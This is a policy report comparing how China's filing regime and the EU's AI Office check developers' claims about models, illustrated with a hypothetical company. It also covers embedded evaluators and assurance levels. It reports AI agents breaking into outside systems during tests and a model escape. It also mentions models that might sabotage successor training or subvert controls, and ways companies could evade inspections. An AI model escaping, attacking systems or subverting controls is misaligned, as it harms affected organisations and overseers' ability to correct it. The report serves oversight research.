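The limit on refusals prevents a company from passing by making its model decline every question about politics. The questions that a model should answer cover China's political system, culture, ethnic groups, history and heroes, along with gender, age, occupation and health, so the model has to discuss these subjects acceptably.

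A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, or after answering 15 of the 300 questions that it should refuse. Tarnfield's claimed refusal rate of 99% looks strict by comparison, but the standard is much more specific about the test. It sets the topics and the minimum number of questions, and requires the test to cover every language the service supports. The company filing still writes the questions, so its score depends partly on how hard it makes them. It needs banks of at least 2,000 questions on the 31 risks, 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and must update them every month. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

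### What changed from the 2024 version

Until November 2025, companies used *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The version that replaced it has the same pass marks, but several other things changed.

The 2025 standard is stricter than the 2024 document about how an assessor reaches a result. The 2024 document called for 4,000 items from the training data as a whole, while the new standard calls for 4,000 of each type. For every requirement, it now sets out what an assessor should examine and find, and when the result counts as a failure. The 2024 document allowed a company that fell short on a requirement to explain what it had done and how it planned to comply later. The new standard also adds rules for models that run on phones and includes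 an instruction to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

The 2025 standard also drops the 2024 document's requirement that three people sign an in-house assessment: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. The CAC may still ask for signatures on its own forms. The standard no longer requires a company building on someone else's model to choose one already on file, but the CAC keeps much of that rule's effect by offering an easier route to applications that use a filed model.

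A third omission concerns severe risks. The 2024 document advised companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for these risks. The 2025 standard drops the passage.

### More than a thousand filings, and a lighter route

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports a total of 748 at the end of 2025, so companies completed more filings in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The number of new services in the agency's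 notices also rose during the year, from 48 in March to 72 in May, 120 in July and 124 in September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

One of Bit Wise's lawyers said in 2024, when the total was below 200, that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering a full review for high-risk models only. The CAC now completes more than two filings a day on average. It may have more testers or better tools than in 2024, or it may be spending less time testing each service, and the published counts are consistent with either explanation.

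If an application calls a model that is already on file, through an API or similar means, its operator registers with the local CAC office instead of going through the full filing. By the end of October, operators had registered 955 applications this way, 224 of them in September and October. If Tarnfield-2 were on file, a company that built a homework helper on it would need only local registration. Filed and registered services must both display the model's name and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on the product's details page, so that users can check that the app runs on an approved model.

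The light route makes sense if an application behaves much like the model it calls. But the operator can add its own system prompt, documents and tools, which can change the answers. The test of the original service is then weaker evidence about how the application behaves. The CAC's notice does not say that local offices test applications again.

### Registration or licence?

Scholars disagree about whether the generative AI filing amounts to a licence. The CAC's word for it, *beian*, means putting something on record. According to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Chinese authorities keep such records of construction projects, published books and even the colour of cars, and don't intend them as licences. But Sheehan found that once generative AI arrived in 2023, regulators made the process more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they "felt satisfied with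 the safety and security of the models".

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, came close to the opposite conclusion in a passage that Bit Wise contrasts with Sheehan's. She reports that, according to lawyers, many AI firms no longer needed a licence before launching a public service and only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. On this view, the authorities were easing the rules to help the industry grow.

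For public chatbots, the later evidence supports Sheehan's account. Bit Wise's lawyers described repeated testing and correction in 2024, and Woo's report at the end of 2025 still described a test that companies must pass before release. Zhang's description fits the local registration of applications much better, and part of the disagreement may come from treating this registration and the process for public chatbots as the same. The shorter waiting times and one-on-one guidance in Beijing support Zhang's broader point that the authorities want companies to pass.

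The strictness of the process is hard to measure because nobody formally fails. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China and found that about 45% had completed the filing. Officials had not necessarily held back the rest, since research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public. Still, an authority that can delay a product indefinitely has most of the power of a licensing authority, and the company has no formal refusal to challenge.

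A new law could settle the matter. The legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published a draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. A model law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and elsewhere would create an explicit licence for high-risk AI activities.

Lawyers also disagree about who tests the models. Some told Bit Wise that provincial CAC offices run their own tests, and others that these offices only forward documents to Beijing. Some said the CAC had outsourced testing to agencies they could not name. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* summarises a 2024 Financial Times report that the CAC was making companies submit their models for government testing. Bit Wise suggests that practice may differ between provinces. The quality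 of a test depends on the tester's skill and independence, which outsiders can't judge without knowing who the tester is.

### What the tests reach

Officials mostly check what a service says about politically and legally sensitive subjects. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content was the priority, and according to the Financial Times many of the questions concern political topics and President Xi Jinping. Outsiders can easily see the effect. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, asked the same questions in Chinese from accounts set to New York, all kept strictly to the official line on China's political system and territorial claims. Officials can verify this kind of behaviour fairly well with black-box access, because they know what answers they want and can read the ones they get.

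The main weakness of a test account is that the company creates it, so Tarnfield would know which requests came from inspectors and could treat them differently from ordinary users' requests.

A test account also shows the finished service with its filters, not the bare model. The 2025 standard applies the 90% pass mark to the model's direct output, before any further processing. An official who sees only the filtered answers can't confirm that the model meets that mark and has to rely on the company's own report. Filtered and direct output can differ greatly. According to Woo, much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers downloaded Chinese models and ran them on their own computers, and the researchers concluded that companies add much of it after training. A successful filing is therefore evidence about the service as the company runs it in China, but much weaker evidence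 about how the same weights behave when someone else runs them without the filters.

The standard does not test for dangerous capabilities. Promoting terrorism is among the 31 risks, but the ability to plan a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon isn't. Tarnfield could successfully file Tarnfield-2 without running the cyberattack test in its third claim. Refusals may stop a capable model from helping an ordinary user, so testing for them offers some protection, but the tests don't show what the model could do if someone got around the refusals. Matt Sheehan told The Wall Street Journal that recent tests had found Chinese chatbots easier than American ones to trick in English, and that "a motivated user" could still get dangerous information out of them. Officials don't publish their questions, so they may be asking about these risks in private.

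The standard's checks on training data are much more thorough than a test account would allow. An assessor should draw at least 1,000 items from the data that the company collected itself and confirm that each has a record of its date and source. The assessor should also inspect 10% of the contracts for purchased data and the licences for 10% of the open-source datasets. This outside-the-box access could reveal a pirate library in Tarnfield's records, although a sample can miss a small source. The checks on copyright are weaker. An assessor reads the company's policy, interviews the person in charge of intellectual property, looks at the complaint records and puts test questions to the service, but doesn't have to search the data for pirated books.

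It is unclear how much of this officials do themselves. The 2024 document let companies run the whole assessment or hire someone to do it, and the 2025 standard is written for companies, authorities and outside evaluators. The Financial Times reported that the government's evaluation extends to training data and safety procedures. But the five documents in Bit Wise's list don't include the dataset, so an official who reads only those relies on the company's account of what the dataset contains.

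After release, officials mainly look for bad content and unapproved products. In a three-month campaign in 2025, the authorities removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content that they considered illegal or harmful. In the first phase of another campaign in 2026, they dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million items, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The authorities keep watching the market, but they can't tell from a removed post whether the model behind a service is still the one they tested.

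The CAC relies largely on companies to report and assess changes to their models after filing. The Interim Measures require companies to update their filings when things change, and under the 2025 standard they should repeat their own safety assessment after an important update to a model. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to one filing out of more than a thousand, but AI companies update their models far more often than that. Either most updates don't count as changes to a filing or companies aren't reporting them. In both cases, a service can display a valid filing number while running a model that no official has tested.

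## Documents first, access on demand: the European Union's rules

The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they made and tested their models. If the EU regulator still has doubts after reading the documents, it can demand to examine the model itself. Developers do not need permission to release a model, and no official has to test it first.

That authority is the European Commission, the EU's executive, which acts through its AI Office. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act of 2024 since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stricter rules apply to systemic-risk models, whose capabilities or reach could lead to large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Experts drafted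 the EU's guidance on these models on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

### The case for a ladder

Tax offices work in a similar way. Everyone files a return, and auditors examine a small share of them. People fill in their returns more carefully because they may be audited, and the tax office can afford audits because the returns help it choose whom to audit.

The same reasoning applies to Tarnfield. The documentation lets an inspector go straight to the entries that look doubtful, instead of spending weeks finding out which versions of Tarnfield-2 exist, which of them the company tested, and how. Tarnfield also has to give its account before the inspection starts, so it can't adjust that account to fit whatever the inspector finds.

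Requesting documents before access also places less of a burden on honest companies. A model's weights are among the most valuable things its developer owns, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. A developer whose documents resolve the authority's questions may never have to give anyone access to its systems, so developers have a good reason to write clear documents.

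Before using its formal powers, the AI Office holds "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office has held these talks since 2025 and treats them as its "first tool of choice", but it may use its formal powers when they are not enough. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that when critics doubt the rules will protect anyone, the EU answers that companies must assess and reduce risks under threat of very large fines or even bans.

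### What the AI Office can read

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, requires developers to keep technical documentation on each general-purpose model, including how they trained and tested it and what the tests showed. They must give this to the AI Office "upon request", so most of it stays in the company's files until the office asks for it, whereas companies must submit Chinese filings and publish Californian transparency reports without being asked. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Open-source models don't need the technical documentation if their weights and architecture are public, unless they are systemic-risk models.

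Most large developers show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. According to the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A signature gives the AI Office a more detailed set of promises, but the Office still has to check whether the company keeps them.

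The transparency chapter includes a template, the *Model Documentation Form*. Without direct access to the model, an official can check some of the form's main entries much more fully than others.

| Entry | What the developer writes | What an official can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Name, versions, release dates | The model's identifier, its public versions, the dates of its first release and its EU release | Announcements and the product itself |
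| Authenticity | A fingerprint of the files, or the web address of the service, "where available" | The public files, if there are any |
| Distribution, licence, permitted uses | How people get the model, and on what terms | The published terms |
| Size | The total number of parameters, to two significant figures | The public files, or the figures for computing power |
| Training effort | Operations, days, chip-days and energy | One another, and the model's size |
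| Data sources | Ticks against six kinds of source, the amount of data, a description of how the company obtained it | The public summary, research papers, lawsuits |
| Data filtering | The methods, if any, for detecting unsuitable sources such as illegal content | Very little |
| Design choices | What the company did in training, and why | Research papers by its staff |

The authenticity entry allows a strong check only if Tarnfield publishes its weights, because anyone can then compute the public file's fingerprint and compare it with the one in the form. If Tarnfield offers the model only as a service, it can instead enter a web address, which shows where to find a model but doesn't identify which model is there.

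The figures on training are more useful than they look, because they constrain one another. As a rule of thumb, training a standard model takes about six operations for each parameter (each of the numbers that make up the weights) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Suppose Tarnfield reports 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Training should then have taken about

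6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

If Tarnfield reports 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold for a systemic-risk model, at least one of its three figures needs explaining. The chip-days provide another check. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 3.4 × 10^19 useful operations a day at 40% of its top speed, so this training run should have needed about a million chip-days. A mismatch may have an innocent explanation. The form asks for the total number of parameters, but many recent models use only some of them for each token, which reduces the number of operations. But the official can now ask the company a precise question. To hide a larger training run, Tarnfield would have to falsify several figures so that they still agreed, which isn't hard for a company that knows the same rule of thumb.

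The descriptive entries are much weaker evidence. The form's recommended lengths are 20 words for the model's architecture, 300 for how the company obtained and selected its data, and 400 for how it detects unsuitable sources. Tarnfield could use those 400 words to describe an excellent filter for pirated books, and an official still wouldn't know whether anyone ran it on the whole dataset.

Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after they put the model on the market. An official who suspects that Tarnfield has changed its account can therefore ask for last year's version and compare it with the current one.

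The AI Office receives some information about systemic-risk models without having to ask for it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must notify the Commission while they are still developing such a model, so officials should know that the model exists before the public does. Signatories then send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before releasing the model. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the report as covering the model's characteristics and how the developer assessed and reduced systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the risk process also applies before a significant update, and judges that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices".

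Tarnfield's cyberattack score belongs in this report. As in California, an official can check that the safeguards fit the score. The official can also question the quality of the test, which SB 53 largely leaves to the company. Signatories to the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) accept that they will often need to use methods that are at least state of the art, so the AI Office could object if Tarnfield ran an old test that most models fail, even if it reported the result honestly. But a reader of the report still can't tell whether the score is right.

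### From a question to a fine

The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission may ask for the documentation described above or any additional information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. The additional information could include test logs, transcripts of the cyberattack test, or a list of the books Tarnfield used in training. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Tarnfield's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible if the reply is wrong.

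Unlike California's attorney general, the AI Office can send questions to every developer on its list without first having a reason to open an investigation. But the reply is still another document from the developer, and at a developer such as Tarnfield, the company's own staff decide which logs are relevant to the question.

The next step is an evaluation of the model. Article 92 allows one in two situations, in both cases after the AI Office has consulted a board of representatives from the member states:

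- The AI Office wants to assess whether the developer is complying, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks from a systemic-risk model, "in particular" after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Commission.

The first condition works much better against a developer that sends vague or patchy answers than against one that lies competently. If Tarnfield's reply is complete, consistent and false, the information may look sufficient, and the AI Office will struggle to justify going further. If this were the only condition, inspectors would be sent to the companies with the worst paperwork, which aren't necessarily the ones with the most to hide.

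The second condition largely fixes this for the most advanced models. The AI Office can use it without first finding fault with any document. The words "in particular" also imply that an alert from the panel is the usual trigger but not a required one. The AI Office could therefore evaluate a systemic-risk model because a rival's similar model proved dangerous, or because an employee had used the whistleblower tool that the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For other general-purpose models, it has to examine the documents first.

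Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". On this wording, an alarming Model Report alone would not justify such an order. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, or have the developer withdraw or recall it, where necessary and appropriate, and the article does not require an evaluation first. If a developer offers during talks to add safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

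Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined if it intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives a misleading answer, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out an order. A company that tests carelessly but in good faith can therefore be fined under Article 101, while SB 53 probably exempts it.

The European Union's fines are large enough to deter some lies by developers, if the AI Office discovers enough of them. In the earlier example, Tarnfield stood to gain $20 million by misreporting its cyberattack score, and California could fine it at most $1 million. If Tarnfield's turnover is $10 billion, the Commission could fine it up to $300 million. At a 5% chance of discovery, the expected fine is at most $15 million, which is less than the gain. It can exceed the gain once the chance of discovery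 passes about 7%.

The Commission decides on the fine itself, while California's attorney general has to sue. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine, and each step in an investigation restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

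### What inspectors may ask for

The Act mentions access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which leaves a lot of room for argument. The Commission settled much of it in July 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August. Article 2 lists the kinds of access that the Commission may demand:

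- *APIs.* This is black-box access at a minimum. Inspectors could send Tarnfield-2 harmful requests and count the refusals.
- *Internal access.* The regulation doesn't define this, but it could include versions and tools that Tarnfield keeps for its own staff, such as the model without its filters.
- *Source code.* Inspectors could read the code for the filters, and perhaps for the router that decides which model answers a request.
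- *Weights.* Inspectors could run the model themselves, study its internal activity and train it further to find out what it can do.
- *Hosting infrastructure.* These are the computers that run the model. Inspectors could look at which file of weights the public service loads, which bears directly on Tarnfield's identity claim.
- *The system's state during an interaction.* Inspectors could see and change what is going on inside the system while it is answering.

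Access may also include, but isn't limited to, "all levels of access granted to employees". This standard is clever because it adjusts to each company. The Commission can ask for whatever access Tarnfield's own safety testers have without knowing the name of every internal tool. The standard also makes it harder for a company to claim that some kind of access is technically impossible, since somebody there already has it.

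The rest of Article 2 addresses ways a developer could formally comply while obstructing the evaluation. Tarnfield must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the work. The Commission can specify minimum speeds and volumes, so Tarnfield can't meet a request for API access with a connection that allows ten questions an hour. At that rate, the 299 requests needed to support a claimed refusal rate of 99% would take more than a day, and a serious cyberattack test could take months.

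The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors do, where this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions, but the developer still knows that an evaluation is happening. The Commission's request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the AI Office may have talked to the company for weeks beforehand. Tarnfield would have time to prepare, and the regulation doesn't provide for unannounced inspections.

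Article 2 covers access to the model, and its list also leaves out the training data and the records of past tests. Employee-level access might include some of these if the company's systems store them with the model. Otherwise the AI Office has to request them under Article 91 and rely on Tarnfield to hand over the right files. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions entering a developer's offices or questioning its staff. The EU's powers are therefore strongest for checking Tarnfield's claims about what the model is and does now, and weaker for checking the data claim and the part of the testing claim about what the testers did at the time.

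The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, whether it has appointed the expert before, and whether the expert has had a contract with that developer or any other over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban would have excluded many of the best candidates, because most firms that know how to test the most advanced models learned by working for the companies that make them. Under the flexible rule, however, outsiders have to trust the Commission's judgement in each case.

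Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. The Commission can choose them from an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. Tarnfield can submit a reasoned objection to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission can end an appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if the developer proves that the expert never met the criteria.

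### The first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were not as simple as the title suggested, and that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties. He describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests showed that the Office now expected companies to have their documentation ready.

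The Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, later named three topics: security, external evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models. The Commission asked how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. It also asked what access companies gave outside evaluators and what they did about the evaluators' safety recommendations.

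The answers on outside evaluators should be the easiest to check, because the AI Office can ask the evaluators themselves. If Tarnfield says it gave an evaluator a month with the full model, the evaluator can confirm or dispute that. The AI Office has no similar way to check Tarnfield's account of its own security, unless an employee comes forward or there is a security failure.

Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, Euronews reported in October (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October, when it held a special meeting on loss of control, that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of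 (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

The next step may be formal proceedings. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By early December the Commission had announced no decision demanding access to a model. The spokesperson's account suggests that it had made none in these two cases, and nobody outside the Commission has seen how Article 2 works in practice.

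Events have closely followed the sequence of steps in the rules. Documents that a company volunteers are not information gathered under Article 91, so finding them insufficient doesn't satisfy the first condition for an evaluation. Formal requests are the first step towards meeting that condition, and inadequate replies could satisfy it. The AI Office could probably have used the second condition immediately, because both companies make systemic-risk models. It also doesn't have to open proceedings before it asks for access.

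The EU regulator had good reason to ask questions first, however. It wanted to know what had happened in the summer and whether the agents had reached any organisation in the EU, and those answers are in logs and in the memories of staff. An inspector with access to the model's weights could find out whether the model is still capable of such an attack, but not which systems it entered in July.

### Can the AI Office use these powers?

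The most serious legal objection is that the Act may not cover what OpenAI and Anthropic did. Article 2 of the Act (not Article 2 of the 2026 regulation) excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over them.

The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That definition fits a planned trial much better than an accidental escape, even one that led to attacks on real organisations. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The rules give this argument some support, because developers must notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model while they are still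 working on it, and signatories to the Code treat evaluation as part of a model's whole life. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the statute. The Commission's case is considerably weaker if the model involved was not yet on the market when the test took place.

The exemption matters much less for Tarnfield-2 than for a powerful model that a company keeps in-house for research. Because Tarnfield-2 is on sale, its developer has to document how it tested the model, and the AI Office can ask to see the results. California's law gives officials fewer powers in most respects, but it does require large developers to send in summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

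The AI Office also has few people for the job. Before its full powers took effect, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. If a thorough evaluation took five people two months, 40 people working only on evaluations could complete 48 a year. That would cover the main models of 15 companies, but the same people also have to read the reports, draft the requests and negotiate with the developers, and the developers release updates all the time.

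The AI Office's small staff is partly an argument for the ladder, because an office of this size could never test every model, as China tries to do. The office can also hire outside experts and draw on the scientific panel, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser to support its work on testing. But deterrence depends on developers believing that an inspection could happen, and a well-informed company will estimate how many the office can manage. Completing one evaluation would strengthen that belief more than sending another round of letters.

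Most major AI developers are based outside Europe, as are most of their computers and staff. The law applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and a foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can't send officers to California to collect a model's weights, but it can fine the company or restrict its sales in Europe.

Britain's AI Security Institute, by comparison, tests models by agreement with the developers. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. A developer that refuses the Commission in the same way risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. It might still refuse if it expected an inspection to cost more than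 the fine, or if its own government told it to. The Commission would learn something from the refusal, but it would not have verified anything. It also cannot do much about a company that decides to leave the European market.

Developers also worry that outside evaluators' findings could reveal trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that this concern had led Anthropic and OpenAI to seek significant control over what evaluators can publish. The EU's rules largely address this concern. The Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and officials and experts have a legal duty of professional secrecy. The Commission also sets the technical means of access in each case, so it could have inspectors work on Tarnfield's own machines without taking a copy of the weights.

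Such arrangements reduce the risk of a leak but don't remove it. The demand to switch off logging increases part of that risk, because Tarnfield would have no complete record of what the inspectors did. The findings may also stay secret, because the regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish them, though it gives the developer no veto over them. If an evaluation of Tarnfield-2 ended without a fine or an order, customers and other governments might never learn which claims the inspectors had checked, or how thoroughly.

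## Placing inspectors inside the company

Testing a finished OpenAI model would not have caught the problem that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) draws this lesson from the attack and concludes that outside testers need the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it provides outside testing of models for deceptive behaviour.

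Casper and colleagues made the first full case for deeper access in 2024, before the incident. They argued that auditors who can see a company's code, documentation and internal test results can scrutinise how the company built a model and design better tests of their own. They also argued that technical, physical and legal safeguards could protect the company's secrets.

Apollo adds that a model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, including whether staff monitor every copy of a model that they are running. An outsider with only API access can't see such harm or check those procedures.

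Suppose Tarnfield ran its cyberattack test five times, with different tools each time, and reported only the lowest score in its filing. The filing would contain no inconsistency to reveal the omission, and an inspector with API access would see only the released model. An inspector inside the company could look for the other four scores in the test logs or ask the engineers who ran the tests.

Reviews by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, offer some evidence of how far a company's report can fall short (METR 2026). In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk of catastrophe from AI that automates the company's own research. METR agreed that this risk was very low because of later evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. For the next report, in August, Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive internal data.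 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator with only the public report would have had much less evidence for that second judgement.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a detailed plan for giving auditors inside access. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead if a riskier one goes unexamined. For example, a company might carefully filter its public app while its engineers use an unfiltered version that can reach the company's servers.

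The plan grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), so that readers know how much confidence to place in a result.

| Level | What auditors can reach | What they take on the company's word | Can they rule out deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (weeks to a few months) | An API to several versions of the model, with output probabilities and reasoning text; the option to switch some filters off; a few internal documents | How the company trained the model, whether staff follow the documents, and whether other systems exist | No |
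| AAL-2 (months at least) | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing power; interviews with staff from several teams | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | No, though they can catch negligence and cherry-picked results |
| AAL-3 (years) | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; any relevant employee; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works as intended | Mostly, but not a very sophisticated scheme, such as one that compromises the monitoring itself |
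| AAL-4 (continuous) | All of this, plus logs that expose tampering, tests of the chips, inspections without notice and several independent teams | Almost nothing | Yes, except by methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-2 auditor can miss a lot even with honest samples. Suppose Tarnfield has 200 records of test runs, and four of them contradict its filing. An auditor who draws 20 at random has about a 35% chance of seeing at least one of the four, and no chance if Tarnfield deleted them before the auditor arrived. An AAL-3 auditor can read all 200 and, after years at the company, may have watched the tests take place.

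Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, partly because a full account of a company's computing power is hard to produce and auditors at these levels also need tamper-evident logs. Secure hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other could help, but one such system had worked only on small models outside commercial use. AVERI, Brundage's institute, has since tried the approach on Google's Gemini, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

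The other obstacles are organisational. AAL-3 requires accredited auditors who stay for years, funding from outside the company, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports. Brundage and colleagues were still proposing the institutions that would accredit and supervise such auditors. The researchers thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

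Cost is a smaller problem. One very uncertain estimate is that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year. If Tarnfield's turnover is $10 billion, a $5 million annual audit would cost 0.05% of turnover.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar promise. The arrangements that followed are quite different from each other.

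Anthropic began giving employee-level access to six METR researchers in October. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues. METR can assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices in general. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. The company gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

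OpenAI divided the work among four organisations, which it announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task:

- *Apollo Research* has six people at the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether such attempts would be detectable.
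- *METR* looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, it sets its own priorities.
- *Transluce*, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- *Goodfire* analyses the internal activity of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

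Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask to see more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then see where the gaps are, but an assessor can't ask for a record without knowing it exists.

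Employees could point assessors to such records, but OpenAI restricts those conversations. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But under these rules, a Tarnfield engineer who knew of a false test score would probably say nothing to an inspector, because the company would learn of the conversation.

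*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

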